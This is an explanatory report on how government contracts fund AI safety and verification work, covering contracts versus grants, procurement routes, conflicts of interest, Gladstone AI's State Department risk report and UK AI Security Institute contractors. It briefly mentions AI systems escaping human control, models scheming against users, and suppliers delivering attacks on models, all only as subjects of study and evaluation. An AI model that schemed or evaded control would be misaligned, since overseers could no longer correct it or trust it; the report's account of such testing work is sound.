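# Government contracts as a source of funding for AI safety and verification work

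## What governments buy from AI safety organisations, and how

AI safety organisations are companies, charities and research institutes that study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many rely mainly on donations. Some also sell reports, courses, tests and research to government agencies under contract.

Governments spend much less on contracts with AI safety organisations than on AI itself. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A few weeks later the US Commerce Department set up an arrangement worth up to $3 million over as many as five years to test what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. The small contracts matter because the agencies that sign them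 often help to write, enforce or negotiate the rules for AI, and the organisations they contract with tend to have firm views about what those rules should be.

### What the organisations sell

The simplest product is advice. In November 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the US State Department ordered a report on AI risk from Gladstone AI. This company of four people had started in 2021, and its business was briefing officials and producing reports of this kind. Training is a form of advice in which the supplier teaches officials or military officers what the technology can do and where it goes wrong.

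Agencies also buy evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests models it did not build. An agency may pay for the testing itself, the questions and tasks in a test, or the software that runs them. The Commerce Department's chemistry and biology work is one example. The customer is the department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026.

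Governments also fund research on verification technology, which is hardware or software that lets an outsider check a claim about how someone develops or uses AI without seeing everything. For example, a meter on the chips in a data centre could show an inspector how much computing went into a training run and reveal nothing else about the model. Two rival states that had agreed to limit training runs could use such meters to check on each other. Where no law or treaty yet requires such a device, work on it is pre-regulatory, and a public funder such as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for it in anticipation of rules that may never come.

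### Contracts and grants

Under a contract, an agency buys a defined service or product for its own use. A grant funds work of public value that the recipient largely directs, and the recipient owes the funder no service. The United States Code's *Using procurement contracts* (2021) says an agency must use a contract when its main aim is to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. Under *35.003 Policy* in the federal purchasing rules, agencies should fund research that serves another public purpose through a grant or a cooperative agreement (a grant in which officials take a substantial part in the work). So the State Department would use a contract to buy a study for its own decisions, while an agency would normally use a grant to fund research into whether a tamper-proof chip meter is possible.

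For US agencies the choice has practical consequences, according to OSTI's *Grants/Contracts Differences*, a guide from the Energy Department's scientific information office:

| | Contract | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The agency describes the work | The applicant defines the work |
| What the recipient owes | The promised goods or services, to a schedule | Best efforts |
| Who owns the result | Intellectual property may pass to the government | The recipient |
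| Who may publish | The agency may restrict publication | The funder encourages publication |
| When payment comes | As negotiated: in advance, by progress or by performance | Usually in advance |
| Who may walk away | The contractor has no right to terminate | The recipient may stop at any time |

Classified work must go through a contract, so an organisation cannot use a grant to work with secret intelligence on foreign AI programmes. A contractor also needs approval to change key personnel, so a small organisation may have to keep its best people on the client's project.

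Publication matters most to an organisation whose purpose is to warn people. An evaluator who finds something alarming in a model can usually publish it if the work is funded by a grant, but may need the agency's permission if it is done under a contract. The agency may have a good reason to refuse. Suppliers in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, for instance, must develop evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, which is reasonable because a developer who can read a test can train a model to pass it. It is harder to justify keeping the results secret, but a broadly drafted confidentiality clause covers both the test and its results.

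The distinction between grants and contracts is less clear outside the United States. The UK government's *IPR Guidance Note* offers some contract clauses that give the results to the Crown and others that leave them with the supplier. ARIA by default lets recipients own what they make under both grants and research contracts, and it pays both in arrears. An organisation's right to keep and publish its work depends more on the clauses it signs than on whether the agreement is called a grant or a contract.

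### Routes to a contract

In an open tender, the agency publishes what it wants and any qualified supplier may bid, but the process is slow. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, used an open tender for a €9,080,000 package of technical help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes six lots, five of them on particular risks such as cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

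In a direct award, the agency picks one supplier and signs a contract without holding a competition. UK guidance on the Procurement Act 2023, *Direct Award*, allows this only on listed grounds, including extreme urgency that the agency could not have foreseen, the early development of a prototype, and technical reasons why only one supplier can do the job, with no reasonable alternative. In nearly all cases the agency must publish a transparency notice before it signs, so that rivals can examine its reasons.

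Rivals can learn more from some of those reasons than from others. In October 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired SaferAI, an organisation in Paris, for £63,542.92 to review the risk assessment methods of AISI, the department's AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the award notice, gives the ground as an absence of competition for technical reasons. The department entered the same phrase in the form's separate box for an explanation. The claim may well be true in a field this small, but nobody outside the department could tell from the notice.

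A pre-approved supplier list, which the British call a framework, is a middle option between an open tender and a direct award. An agency vets a group of suppliers once and fixes the main terms. Public bodies then place individual contracts, known as call-offs, with or without further competition. According to the UK guidance in *Frameworks*, most frameworks don't oblige anyone to buy anything, and they normally last no more than four years, or eight for defence and security. The United States has a similar arrangement called a blanket purchase agreement. In 2022 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) announced such agreements with 79 vendors for testing military AI, at up to $15 million each. Their combined maximum value was almost $1.2 billion, but the Pentagon had not promised to spend any of it.

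Officials at the US disaster agency FEMA told GAO that they used an existing contract for an AI planning tool because a new one would have made them miss their deadlines. But the existing contract's terms did not allow them to require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

The Commerce Department used an ordering agreement. Under this kind of contract, an agency settles terms with one or more suppliers, then issues task orders as needed, up to a ceiling value. *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, GovernmentContracts.us' copy of the official notice, lists five suppliers, a first year starting in August 2025, four optional further years and a total ceiling of $3 million.

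That ceiling is the most the agency may spend. The obligated amount is the money it has committed, which can be much less. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists $331,800 in obligations by December 2025 for one of the five, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, or 11% of the ceiling. Another, Signature Science (2025), gave the $3 million figure when it announced its selection, but a supplier can be selected for an agreement like this and never receive an order.

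### Why agencies buy, and who else pays

The familiar reason governments buy in expertise is that their pay scales don't let them offer a machine-learning researcher anything like what an AI company pays. Under a contract, the agency pays a price for the work and the supplier sets the salaries, so those pay scales don't apply.

Specialist knowledge is scarce in government. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review described limited access to experts such as data scientists as an obstacle. Staff on one project at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria for choosing between vendors because they lacked the technical knowledge. GAO's review was about buying AI systems, not safety advice, but an agency that has trouble judging a claims-processing tool is unlikely to have people to spare for testing whether a model gives dangerous help with chemistry. It also cannot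 buy a ready-made test. Officials at NIST, the US standards agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet.

Contracts can also be quick, though this depends heavily on the route. When the UK government needed a body to find and recruit experts for the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risk, it published a transparency notice on 23 April 2025 and the award notice 26 days later, on 19 May, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the standard US federal rules can take two years to award, and that by then an agency is no longer buying innovation.

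Governments are not the main funders of AI safety work. Philanthropy has provided much of the money, with Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) the largest donor. AI companies also contribute by hiring outside evaluators to test models before release, or by giving them free access and computing credits. Neither source is neutral, because a foundation has its own opinion about which risks deserve attention, and an AI company that pays for an evaluation is paying for a judgement on itself. Government contracts are best compared with these alternatives, since funding without any conditions is rarely available.

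### Independence and conflicts of interest

Calling an expert "independent" can mean different things. One is independence from the client, which means the supplier can tell the agency what it does not want to hear, and can say so in public. SaferAI's contract is a clear test of this, since the department that paid for the review also runs the institute under review. Gladstone's report for the State Department, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), opens with a statement that the authors alone are responsible for the contents and that their views are not those of the department. Such a disclaimer lets authors reach their own conclusions and lets officials disown those conclusions, but it doesn't show who framed the question.

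An evaluator may also lack independence from the companies it judges. Even if it is frank with its government client, it may rely on an AI developer for fees, early access to models or its staff's next jobs. A supplier's own sales may also compromise its independence. If an organisation advises a government to make evaluations compulsory, the advice may be right, but the government would still want to know that the organisation sells them.

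US purchasing rules treat such ties and interests as organisational conflicts of interest, where a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. The rules originated in the missile programme of the 1950s, when the Air Force had to separate the firm Ramo-Wooldridge's technical advice from its hardware sales. Procurement lawyers distinguish three kinds of conflict, which the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a proposed rewrite of the rules, defines as follows.

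- Biased ground rules: a contractor helps to shape the requirements for another contract that it could then win. In an example from the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest*, the existing text, a company designs a training curriculum, the agency puts it into a request for bids, and the company may not bid to teach it.
- Impaired objectivity: a contractor has some interest that could keep it from giving impartial advice. A firm that helps a regulator process licence applications should not also advise the applicants.
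- Unequal access to information: the government gives a contractor information that rival bidders lack and that would help it win. A firm that closes out old contracts, say, might see a competitor's confidential data.

The rules cover non-profit organisations as well as companies. The proposed text exempts contracts below the threshold for simplified purchasing, which would include an American contract as small as SaferAI's. The definition of unequal access counts only information that came from the government. An evaluator that learned a model's weaknesses through private work for the developer would therefore have no conflict under that heading, though it might well have impaired objectivity.

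An official who finds a conflict of interest can exclude the bidder, bar the contractor from certain later contracts, or require safeguards such as a firewall between teams. Under the proposal, the official could also accept the risk of biased advice if the benefit of hiring that contractor outweighs it. Officials could use that option often in a field with only a handful of qualified suppliers. Another technique in the Federal Register text is to write the contract so that it requires no subjective judgement. The text's examples of tasks that do require it are recommendations, analysis, evaluation, planning and studies, which make up most of what AI safety organisations sell.

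None of this is settled law. Congress ordered the rewrite in December 2022 and set a deadline of June 2024. In July 2026, two years past the deadline, four senators were still asking the responsible officials for a timetable (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). According to GAO, most agencies have meanwhile stopped following the older codified text and now use interim replacements.

Even a finished rule would do little to keep a contractor independent of its government client. The rule is meant to get the government impartial advice, and its definition depends on the contractor's other activities and relationships. It is hardly aimed at a contractor that softens a finding in the hope of a renewal, although a bar on follow-on work would remove some of the temptation.

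### Whether to take the money

The first argument for selling to governments is that the income does not depend on a few donors. A contract may also give the supplier access it could not get otherwise, to classified information, unreleased models and the officials who draft the rules. And an agency that has paid for work has at least some reason to read it. To judge how far these arguments hold, we need to know whether agencies used what they bought, whether any policy changed because of it, and whether suppliers saw anything that a well-funded charity would not have seen.

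However, an organisation that relies on one agency's contracts to pay its staff will find it hard to contradict that agency. Confidentiality clauses can stop it from warning the public. A gradual shift in its research agenda is harder to notice, because staff pursue the available tenders and after a few years are working on whatever governments happened to be buying. A new government can also rename, redirect or close the agency that buys the work, and the American testing centre has had three names since the start of 2025. Useful checks on any supplier are whether it has ever published something its client disliked, whether its work still matches its original aims, and what happened to its contracts when the politics changed.

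## Gladstone AI: advice and training for the US State Department and the military

Gladstone AI is a small for-profit company in Alexandria, Virginia, that sells reports, AI courses and software to US agencies. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had earlier run an AI start-up, founded it with Mark Beall, who came from the Pentagon. According to his staff biography at Thunderbird School of Global Management, *Mark Beall*, he was the first head of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and led the design of the Defense Department's AI education strategy. Gladstone's best-known product is the report on AI risk it wrote for the State Department.

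### How the report came about

The brothers began briefing US officials on the dangers of AI in 2021. In Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, they recalled that officials usually agreed the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year they found an office that was responsible, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. After briefings by Jeremie Harris and Beall, the bureau invited bids in October 2022 for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won, and the department commissioned the report in November under a $250,000 contract.

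So the firm helped create the demand it then met. This is hard to avoid with a new risk, because an agency won't pay to study something it has never heard of. Briefing officials is also different from writing the tender's requirements, which would have raised the problem of biased ground rules.

The study took thirteen months. Harris and colleagues spoke with more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, at cloud computing providers and AI safety organisations, and at the leading AI companies, where some of the contacts were informal. According to Time, the companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. In 2023 the firm also wrote a survey of AI technologies, labelled "Deliverable 2", so the department seems to have paid for more than one document. The firm delivered the final 247-page plan to the department on 26 February 2024, and it became public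 on 11 March.

That is a lot of work for $250,000. If the three authors had worked on it full time, the money would come to about $77,000 per person per year, before overheads.

### What the plan recommended

The plan deals with the dangers of weaponisation, where someone uses AI to design or carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an AI system outmanoeuvres the people who built it. Gladstone AI argued that competition makes both worse, since the first company to build human-level AI could expect most of the profit.

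They proposed five lines of effort, starting with steps the executive branch could take within one to three years:

- Interim safeguards, including export controls on AI chips and an "AI Observatory" to keep the government's picture of the field up to date.
- Preparation for emergencies, through training for officials, a list of warning signs and contingency plans.
- Public funding for technical safety research and for standards.
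- A new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license AI development, together with civil and criminal liability.
- International law, with an International AI Agency to monitor and verify that states comply.

The plan's regulatory proposals centre on computing power. It would be illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount, and training above a lower amount would require a government licence. The plan bases these limits on a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best in existence. A regulator decides how much warning the country's contingency planners need, then works back to a limit on training. In the plan's worked example, the target was 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, under worst-case assumptions.

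*On the Gladstone Report* (2024), a review by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the example's thresholds, measured in arithmetic operations during training. Regulation would begin at 10²³ operations. From 10²⁴, a leak of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would count as a possible irreversible national security risk. From 10²⁵, training would be banned because the risk of losing control would be too high. An outside estimate put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, about twice the top threshold, so the example would have outlawed the training of models that companies were already selling.

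The authors also proposed that the government explore granting export licences only for chips with a built-in way to detect large training runs. They wanted it to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. They conceded that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, and that controls on chips might eventually stop working. They suggested that a regulator could try to block the publication of research on efficiency, although this might harm American companies and prove unfeasible.

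The opening disclaimer distanced the State Department from these proposals, and the authors added that some might be flawed and needed checking by experts. These caveats had little effect on press coverage. Time's headline attributed the warning of extinction to a "government-commissioned report". Mowshowitz thought that official backing might help newcomers take the arguments seriously. If so, the firm gained authority from its contract with the State Department, even though the department had declined to endorse the proposals.

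The firm may also have faced pressure over its wording. In a 2025 online comment, Edouard Harris recalled strong resistance "behind the scenes" to printing words such as "extinction" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every area). He didn't say who resisted, so it is unclear whether the client was involved. Both words appear in the published summary, which suggests that the resistance to at least those two words failed.

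### Criticisms and replies

Mowshowitz shares most of the firm's worries and believed most of its findings, but he thought the evidence would not persuade an informed sceptic. To show that leading AI companies were unprepared for a loss of control, Gladstone relied on accounts from three of its roughly 200 interviewees. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried people. Mowshowitz wanted statistics, such as the percentage of interviewees who thought their own company unprepared. The lack of such statistics seems to be the study's most serious weakness. The firm had unusually good access and could have asked everyone a few standard questions and counted the answers, though some informal contacts might have refused.

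Gladstone reported that the people it asked put the chance of an AI catastrophe during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. None occurred, which counts only slightly against estimates of that size. Mowshowitz complained that the question was too vague, because "global and irreversible" effects could include the result of an election.

Mowshowitz also found that the plan left out what he considered the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments often regulate badly and that large companies often end up steering the regulator. He believes AI is dangerous enough to justify rules anyway. But a client deciding whether to act needs to see the strongest case against acting, and an adviser who already favours action may not think to supply it.

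The numerical thresholds drew the most attention. Mowshowitz called them too aggressive and said the lowest sane level for an outright ban was 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the figure in the example. Edouard Harris replied that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent limits. He said any fixed number would soon be out of date. The plan's summary supports him, since it describes the scheme as an example and says regulators would be expected to set their own thresholds. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said readers will treat an example as a proposal, so an author should choose numbers he would defend. Harris's reply did not address the criticism of the interviews.

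Other experts doubted that the plan was practical. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs without some outside shock. American policy at the time required more transparency above a threshold but set no upper limit. Allen also asked whether a ban on open weights would simply send developers to Europe. Edouard Harris defended the ban on the grounds that publishing a model is irreversible and users can cheaply strip out its safeguards. His argument doesn't explain how an American ban would bind Europeans, so the plan would have to rely on its proposals for international law to answer Allen. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) quotes the data scientist David Bader, who was less critical and saw "a lot of hype" alongside many real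 threats.

### What the government did with it

The State Department did not answer Time's questions about whether the bureau had added AI to the risks it monitors. More than two years after publication, the United States has no licensing agency for advanced AI and no legal limit on training compute.

One later programme from the same bureau does overlap with the plan. The U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* offered $2 million in grants, eight times the value of Gladstone's contract, with a deadline of 31 May 2024. The theft of advanced models was one of Gladstone's main concerns, but officials had plenty of other reasons to worry about it, so the overlap doesn't show that the plan prompted the grants.

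The plan may have had a more general effect on how officials think. Edouard Harris wrote in 2025 that entire government offices now took AGI seriously, whereas in 2023 he would have been lucky to find one person who did. He gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. If Harris is right, essays that no agency had commissioned changed more minds in government than a report the State Department had paid for. That is evidence against contracts being an especially good way to gain influence, although the two documents reached officials within months of each other and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

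### Courses, software and a campaign

Gladstone's regular business is teaching. HigherGov's *Gladstone.Ai*, a profile drawn from federal registration data, lists computer training as the company's main line of work. For a small firm, courses have an advantage over reports because almost any agency may want its staff to understand AI, and the firm can reuse much of each course with the next group. A report on AI risk needs a client responsible for that risk, and the brothers spent months looking for one.

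The company also sells software. The SI Lab's *Gladstone AI*, an entry in a vendor directory, describes a web application that uses GPT-4 to search and summarise procurement contracts for government buyers. The application is called AI Observatory, which is also the name of the monitoring body that the plan urged the government to create. The two do different jobs, and the shared name may not mean they are connected.

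The overlap is more substantial in training, where Gladstone advised the government to invest in educating officials about AI and also sells that education. The advice could still be sound, and GAO's findings on the shortage of expertise in agencies support it. But the firm stood to profit if the department followed it, and that kind of interest can impair objectivity. The published plan should at least declare the interest next to the recommendation.

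Gladstone's independence from donors is a point in its favour. Mowshowitz noted that it had no funding from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that provides much of the funding for AI safety. A firm without outside investors also avoids pressure from them to grow or to go easy on other companies they own. Neither kind of independence protects a firm from pressure by its customers, which in Gladstone's case are the agencies it advises.

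Beall left the company to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. Time reported his departure on 11 March 2024, the day the super PAC launched and the plan became public. The super PAC aimed to raise millions of dollars and have Congress pass AI safety legislation by the end of the year. It did not disclose its funding commitments.

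Beall had left by then, so Gladstone was not campaigning while it advised the department. But he was one of the plan's three named authors, and he had been chief executive when the firm briefed the bureau before the tender. An official could fairly wonder whether the thirteen months of interviews had shaped the recommendations or the authors had settled on them beforehand. A purely commercial motive is less likely, though, because someone who gives up a job selling to the government to campaign for a law probably believes in it. The practical danger for a firm that depends on agencies is that a later administration with different views on AI comes to regard it as partisan.

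### The Air Force contract

Gladstone's government work continued after the change of administration in January 2025. On 20 June 2025 the Air Force gave it a three-year contract called "Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence" to support the 412th Test Wing, which tests aircraft. HigherGov's *FA930125D0005* lists a ceiling of $4,999,999 and a limit of $3 million on any single order. The competition was open, but Gladstone was the only bidder.

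Federal Compass' *Air Force Award* lists two orders, one for $570,000 on the day of the award and one for $150,000 on 30 January 2026. They total $720,000, or 14% of the ceiling. Three years at $720,000 a year would come to about $2.2 million, less than half of the ceiling.

Gladstone also received earlier funding from the Air Force. Sweetspot, another contracts database, lists $1,436,000 in active obligations to the company (*GLADSTONE.AI, INC*), all from the Air Force. Subtracting the flight-test orders leaves about $716,000, which probably paid for courses, since Federal Compass describes the company's Air Force work as mainly education and training.

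| Customer | Work | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Report on AI risk, 2022–2024 | $250,000 (contract value) |
| Air Force | Probably training | About $716,000 obligated |
| Air Force | AI in flight testing, from June 2025 | $720,000 obligated, ceiling $4,999,999 |

By these figures, the State Department provided about 15% of the money and the Air Force provided the rest. The flight-test orders alone are worth nearly three times as much as the risk report, and the ceiling is twenty times as high. The count may be incomplete because a sister company could have held other contracts. That company, which has its own entry in HigherGov's *Gladstone Ai Usa*, probably held the contract for the risk report, which does not appear among the Air Force contractor's awards.

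Gladstone's known federal income has moved towards helping an agency adopt AI, though this is not an entirely new direction. The firm registered as a training company in 2023, while it was still writing the report, and its procurement software is a tool for using AI. The founders would probably see no contradiction, since the plan refers throughout to "responsible AI development and adoption". The flight-test work could also be partly safety work, because test engineers need to know when an AI tool is unreliable, but the only public description of the contract is its title.

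The shift does matter for the firm's next piece of advice. If the State Department asked Gladstone whether the armed forces were adopting AI too quickly, the firm would be judging the plans of its largest known customer, which could still order up to $4.3 million more in work under the flight-test contract.

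## The UK AI Security Institute and its contractors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models, often before their developers release them, and tells ministers and officials what it finds. It is part of the science department, DSIT, which signs its contracts. Unlike the State Department bureau that hired Gladstone, AISI has plenty of expertise of its own. According to *The Alignment Project*, AISI's page about one of its grant programmes, it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They can judge what a contractor delivers, and seem to buy outside work mainly to get more tests than they could write themselves, or to bring in specialists in fields such as biology and hacking.

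Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model for testing and relies on the developers' goodwill. This complicates AISI's choice of contractor, because a supplier that already works with the developers will know their models well but also has its own reasons to keep them happy.

### What AISI has bought

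DSIT publishes its awards on two government websites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender. The notices cover at least fourteen AISI contracts between September 2023 and January 2026, worth £18.2 million in total.

| Supplier | Task | Value | Route | Start and length | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | AI safety research | £487,325 | Direct award | September 2023, 2 months | Contracts Finder |
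| Faculty | Research on jailbreaks, spear-phishing, biological data and multimodal models | £1,054,475 | Direct award | January 2024, 3 months | Contracts Finder |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations for models that use tools | £235,084 | Direct award | January 2024, length not given | Find a Tender |
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | Cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice | £195,434, raised to £293,151 | Direct award | February 2024, 12 weeks | Contracts Finder |
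| Rethink Priorities | Sets of evaluation tasks | £155,012 | Direct award | February 2024, length not given | Find a Tender |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Call-off, 4 bids | July 2024, length not given | Find a Tender |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2,300,000 | Call-off | October 2024, 5 months | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | Survey of safeguards and criminal misuse | £298,630 | Call-off | November 2024, under 5 months | Contracts Finder |
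| Capgemini | "Strategic Business Partner" for developing evaluations | £1,875,000 | Call-off | December 2024, over 3 months | Contracts Finder |
| Mila | Staffing the International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | Direct award | June 2025, 10 months | DSIT |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations | £5,000,000 | Call-off, 18 bids | July 2025, length not given | Find a Tender |
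| Prolific | Participants for human studies | £5,000,000 | Call-off, 2 bids | August 2025, length not given | Find a Tender |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | Direct award | October 2025, length not given | Find a Tender |
| RAND Europe | Methods for spotting AI risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 | Call-off | January 2026, 6 months | Contracts Finder |

The true total is higher because DSIT also published awards for "strategy services" (Find Tender's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025)) and general research support (Find Tender's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024)). In June 2026, it gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue security and programme support at AISI (Find Tender's *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services* (2026)).

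The size of a contract is a poor guide to the supplier's influence. Prolific's £5 million pays for a platform and experiment participants. AISI planned about 20 "human uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI model improves people's performance at a task, with an average of 200 participants for about four hours each. It also wanted 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with around 1,000 participants. Prolific can do this work without forming any opinion about AI, while the whole purpose of SaferAI's contract, which is worth about an eightieth as much, is to get SaferAI's opinion.

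Most of the other suppliers fall in between, because writing a test means deciding what counts as dangerous. They may also work closely with AISI's staff. Under a safeguards research contract from September 2024, for example, the supplier's team meets an AISI researcher once a week (Contracts Finder, 2024). The two sides agree precise requirements at the start, and the supplier then regularly delivers new attacks on AI models, defences against those attacks, and datasets of requests that a model should refuse. An arrangement like this lets AISI steer the research as it proceeds and gives the supplier a weekly chance to influence what AISI thinks is worth testing.

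### How much competition there was

DSIT made direct awards for all five contracts in the table that it signed before July 2024. For four of them, both of Faculty's and those with FutureHouse and Rethink Priorities, it gave the same justification, changing only the supplier's name. It said that competition was absent for technical reasons and that nobody else could supply the service.

Later tenders cast some doubt on those claims. In February 2024, according to Find Tender's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024), only Rethink Priorities could supply sets of tasks for evaluating AI systems. Seventeen months later, 18 organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid for the cyber and autonomy contract. FutureHouse was supposedly the only possible supplier of biology evaluations in January 2024, but Find Tender's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records four bids for chemistry and biology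 benchmarks by July.

The early claims may have been true when officials made them, since the jobs weren't identical and the field was growing fast, but haste is a simpler explanation. Faculty's first contract ended on 3 November 2023, the day after the government's AI Safety Summit closed, and its notice links to the summit. The second started on 11 January 2024, although Find a Tender lists 16 January as the date the parties concluded it. Urgency is an understandable reason to skip a competition, but it's a weak legal one when the government set the deadline itself by calling a summit.

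From July 2024 DSIT mostly used call-offs from a "dynamic purchasing system" for AI, a pre-approved supplier list that new firms can join at any time. Direct awards fell from all of the listed spending before that month to about 5% afterwards. This is an improvement, although a call-off doesn't always involve competition. Contracts Finder uses the same label for a small competition and for a direct purchase from the list, and its notices for Smarter Society, Capgemini and RAND Europe don't include the number of bids. Across the whole table, contracts with at least two recorded bids make up 57% of the money and direct awards 17%. The notices don't show how much competition there was for the remaining 26%.

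The notices are also hard to find. The Prolific notice is titled "5000000" and the FutureHouse one "235084", apparently because someone entered the price in the title field. The notice for SaferAI's review is titled "Justification". Anyone searching by title for AI contracts would miss all three. DSIT published the Smarter Society award on 9 October 2025, more than six months after the contract had ended and too late for a rival or a journalist to raise a useful objection.

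### Short contracts

Eight of the contracts in the table have published start and end dates, and seven of those lasted about six months or less. Four ended on 31 March, the last day of the government's financial year, so annual budgets probably explain some of the short terms. AISI also has good reason to avoid long commitments, because a test that was hard for models in January may be useless by December.

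Short contracts are hard on small suppliers. A consultancy the size of Capgemini can reassign people for a fifteen-week project, but a specialist non-profit would have to take staff off its own research or hire people for a job that ends before they have settled in. Short contracts do keep a supplier from relying on AISI for years of income. However, they also leave it nearly always waiting for a decision on its next contract, so it is rarely free of the temptation to soften a finding.

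These contracts also favour the existing supplier. In April 2024, DSIT amended the Pattern Labs notice to extend the contract and raise its value by exactly half. It justified Avella's 2026 award by the need for "immediate continuity of delivery", and published the award notice six days after the transparency notice, which left rivals little time to object. Officials can reasonably argue that changing suppliers partway through a project would cause delay, but a longer initial contract would have given them time for a proper competition.

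### Intermediaries, and who works under the Rethink Priorities contract

AISI pays some organisations to find or manage other suppliers. Smarter Society administered a fund for outside evaluations, which AISI hoped would "massively increase" the number of tests it could run. Its £2.3 million contract presumably includes payments to the people who wrote the tests, since that would be a huge fee for five months of administration, but the notice doesn't list the fee and the payments separately. Capgemini's £1.875 million contract was to help AISI develop a market in safety research and work with a series of evaluation partners. The two contracts total almost £4.2 million, and neither notice names any of the evaluators.

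Through an intermediary, AISI can reach a lone researcher who would never register for a government purchasing system, and can do so within weeks. But a check for conflicts of interest at Smarter Society wouldn't turn up an evaluator who also consults for an AI company. AISI may know who all these people are, but the public cannot find out from the record.

The same uncertainty affects Rethink Priorities UK's £5 million contract, one of the two largest on the list. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) names Rethink Priorities UK as the sole contractor and mentions no subcontractor. DSIT weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. It first estimated the contract at £2.5 million, and the notice doesn't explain why the final figure was twice that.

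Rethink Priorities is a non-profit research group that had already sold AISI some evaluation tasks, so its own staff may be doing the work. However, Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* also describes a "fiscal sponsorship" programme, in which the group receives grants, hires staff, signs contracts and sends invoices for projects that have no legal entity of their own. Fees typically start at 14%, which would be £700,000 on a contract of this size. The founders of a sponsored project keep their authority to make decisions, according to Rethink Priorities' invitation for 2024 applications. If the AISI work belongs to a sponsored project, the project's founders are directing the research, even though Rethink Priorities signed the contract.

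Apollo Research is a plausible candidate. It evaluates models for leading AI companies, particularly for whether they scheme against their users, and Rethink Priorities lists it as a former sponsored project. But this is only a guess based on the overlap in subject and dates. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, and did not mention an AISI contract. It also said that it had raised money from investors, had set up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, and would continue to evaluate models for the companies that build them. If Apollo is the evaluator, its commercial interests changed considerably about six months after DSIT signed the contract. DSIT could settle this by publicly naming the people or organisations doing the work.

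Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, is a more transparent intermediary. It finds, employs and pays the specialists who write the International AI Safety Report, while AISI provides the secretariat. DSIT said it awarded the contract directly because the Secretary of State had reappointed Mila's Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and the writers needed to be accountable to him, which they would be if his own institute employed them. The British government still appoints the chair and pays for the staff, so the arrangement isn't fully independent of it, but the writers answer to Bengio rather than to an AISI manager. DSIT also recorded that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, but it didn't publish the contents.

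### Suppliers that also work for AI companies

Several of AISI's suppliers have ties to the industry whose products AISI tests. Pattern Labs said on its recruitment page that it was collaborating with "top AI frontier labs and governments". FutureHouse and Faculty have both received grants from the AI Safety Fund, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Faculty's grant was for automated attacks that probe models for biosecurity risks, and FutureHouse's was for benchmarks on AI-designed experiments. Each project is similar to what the recipient had sold to AISI.

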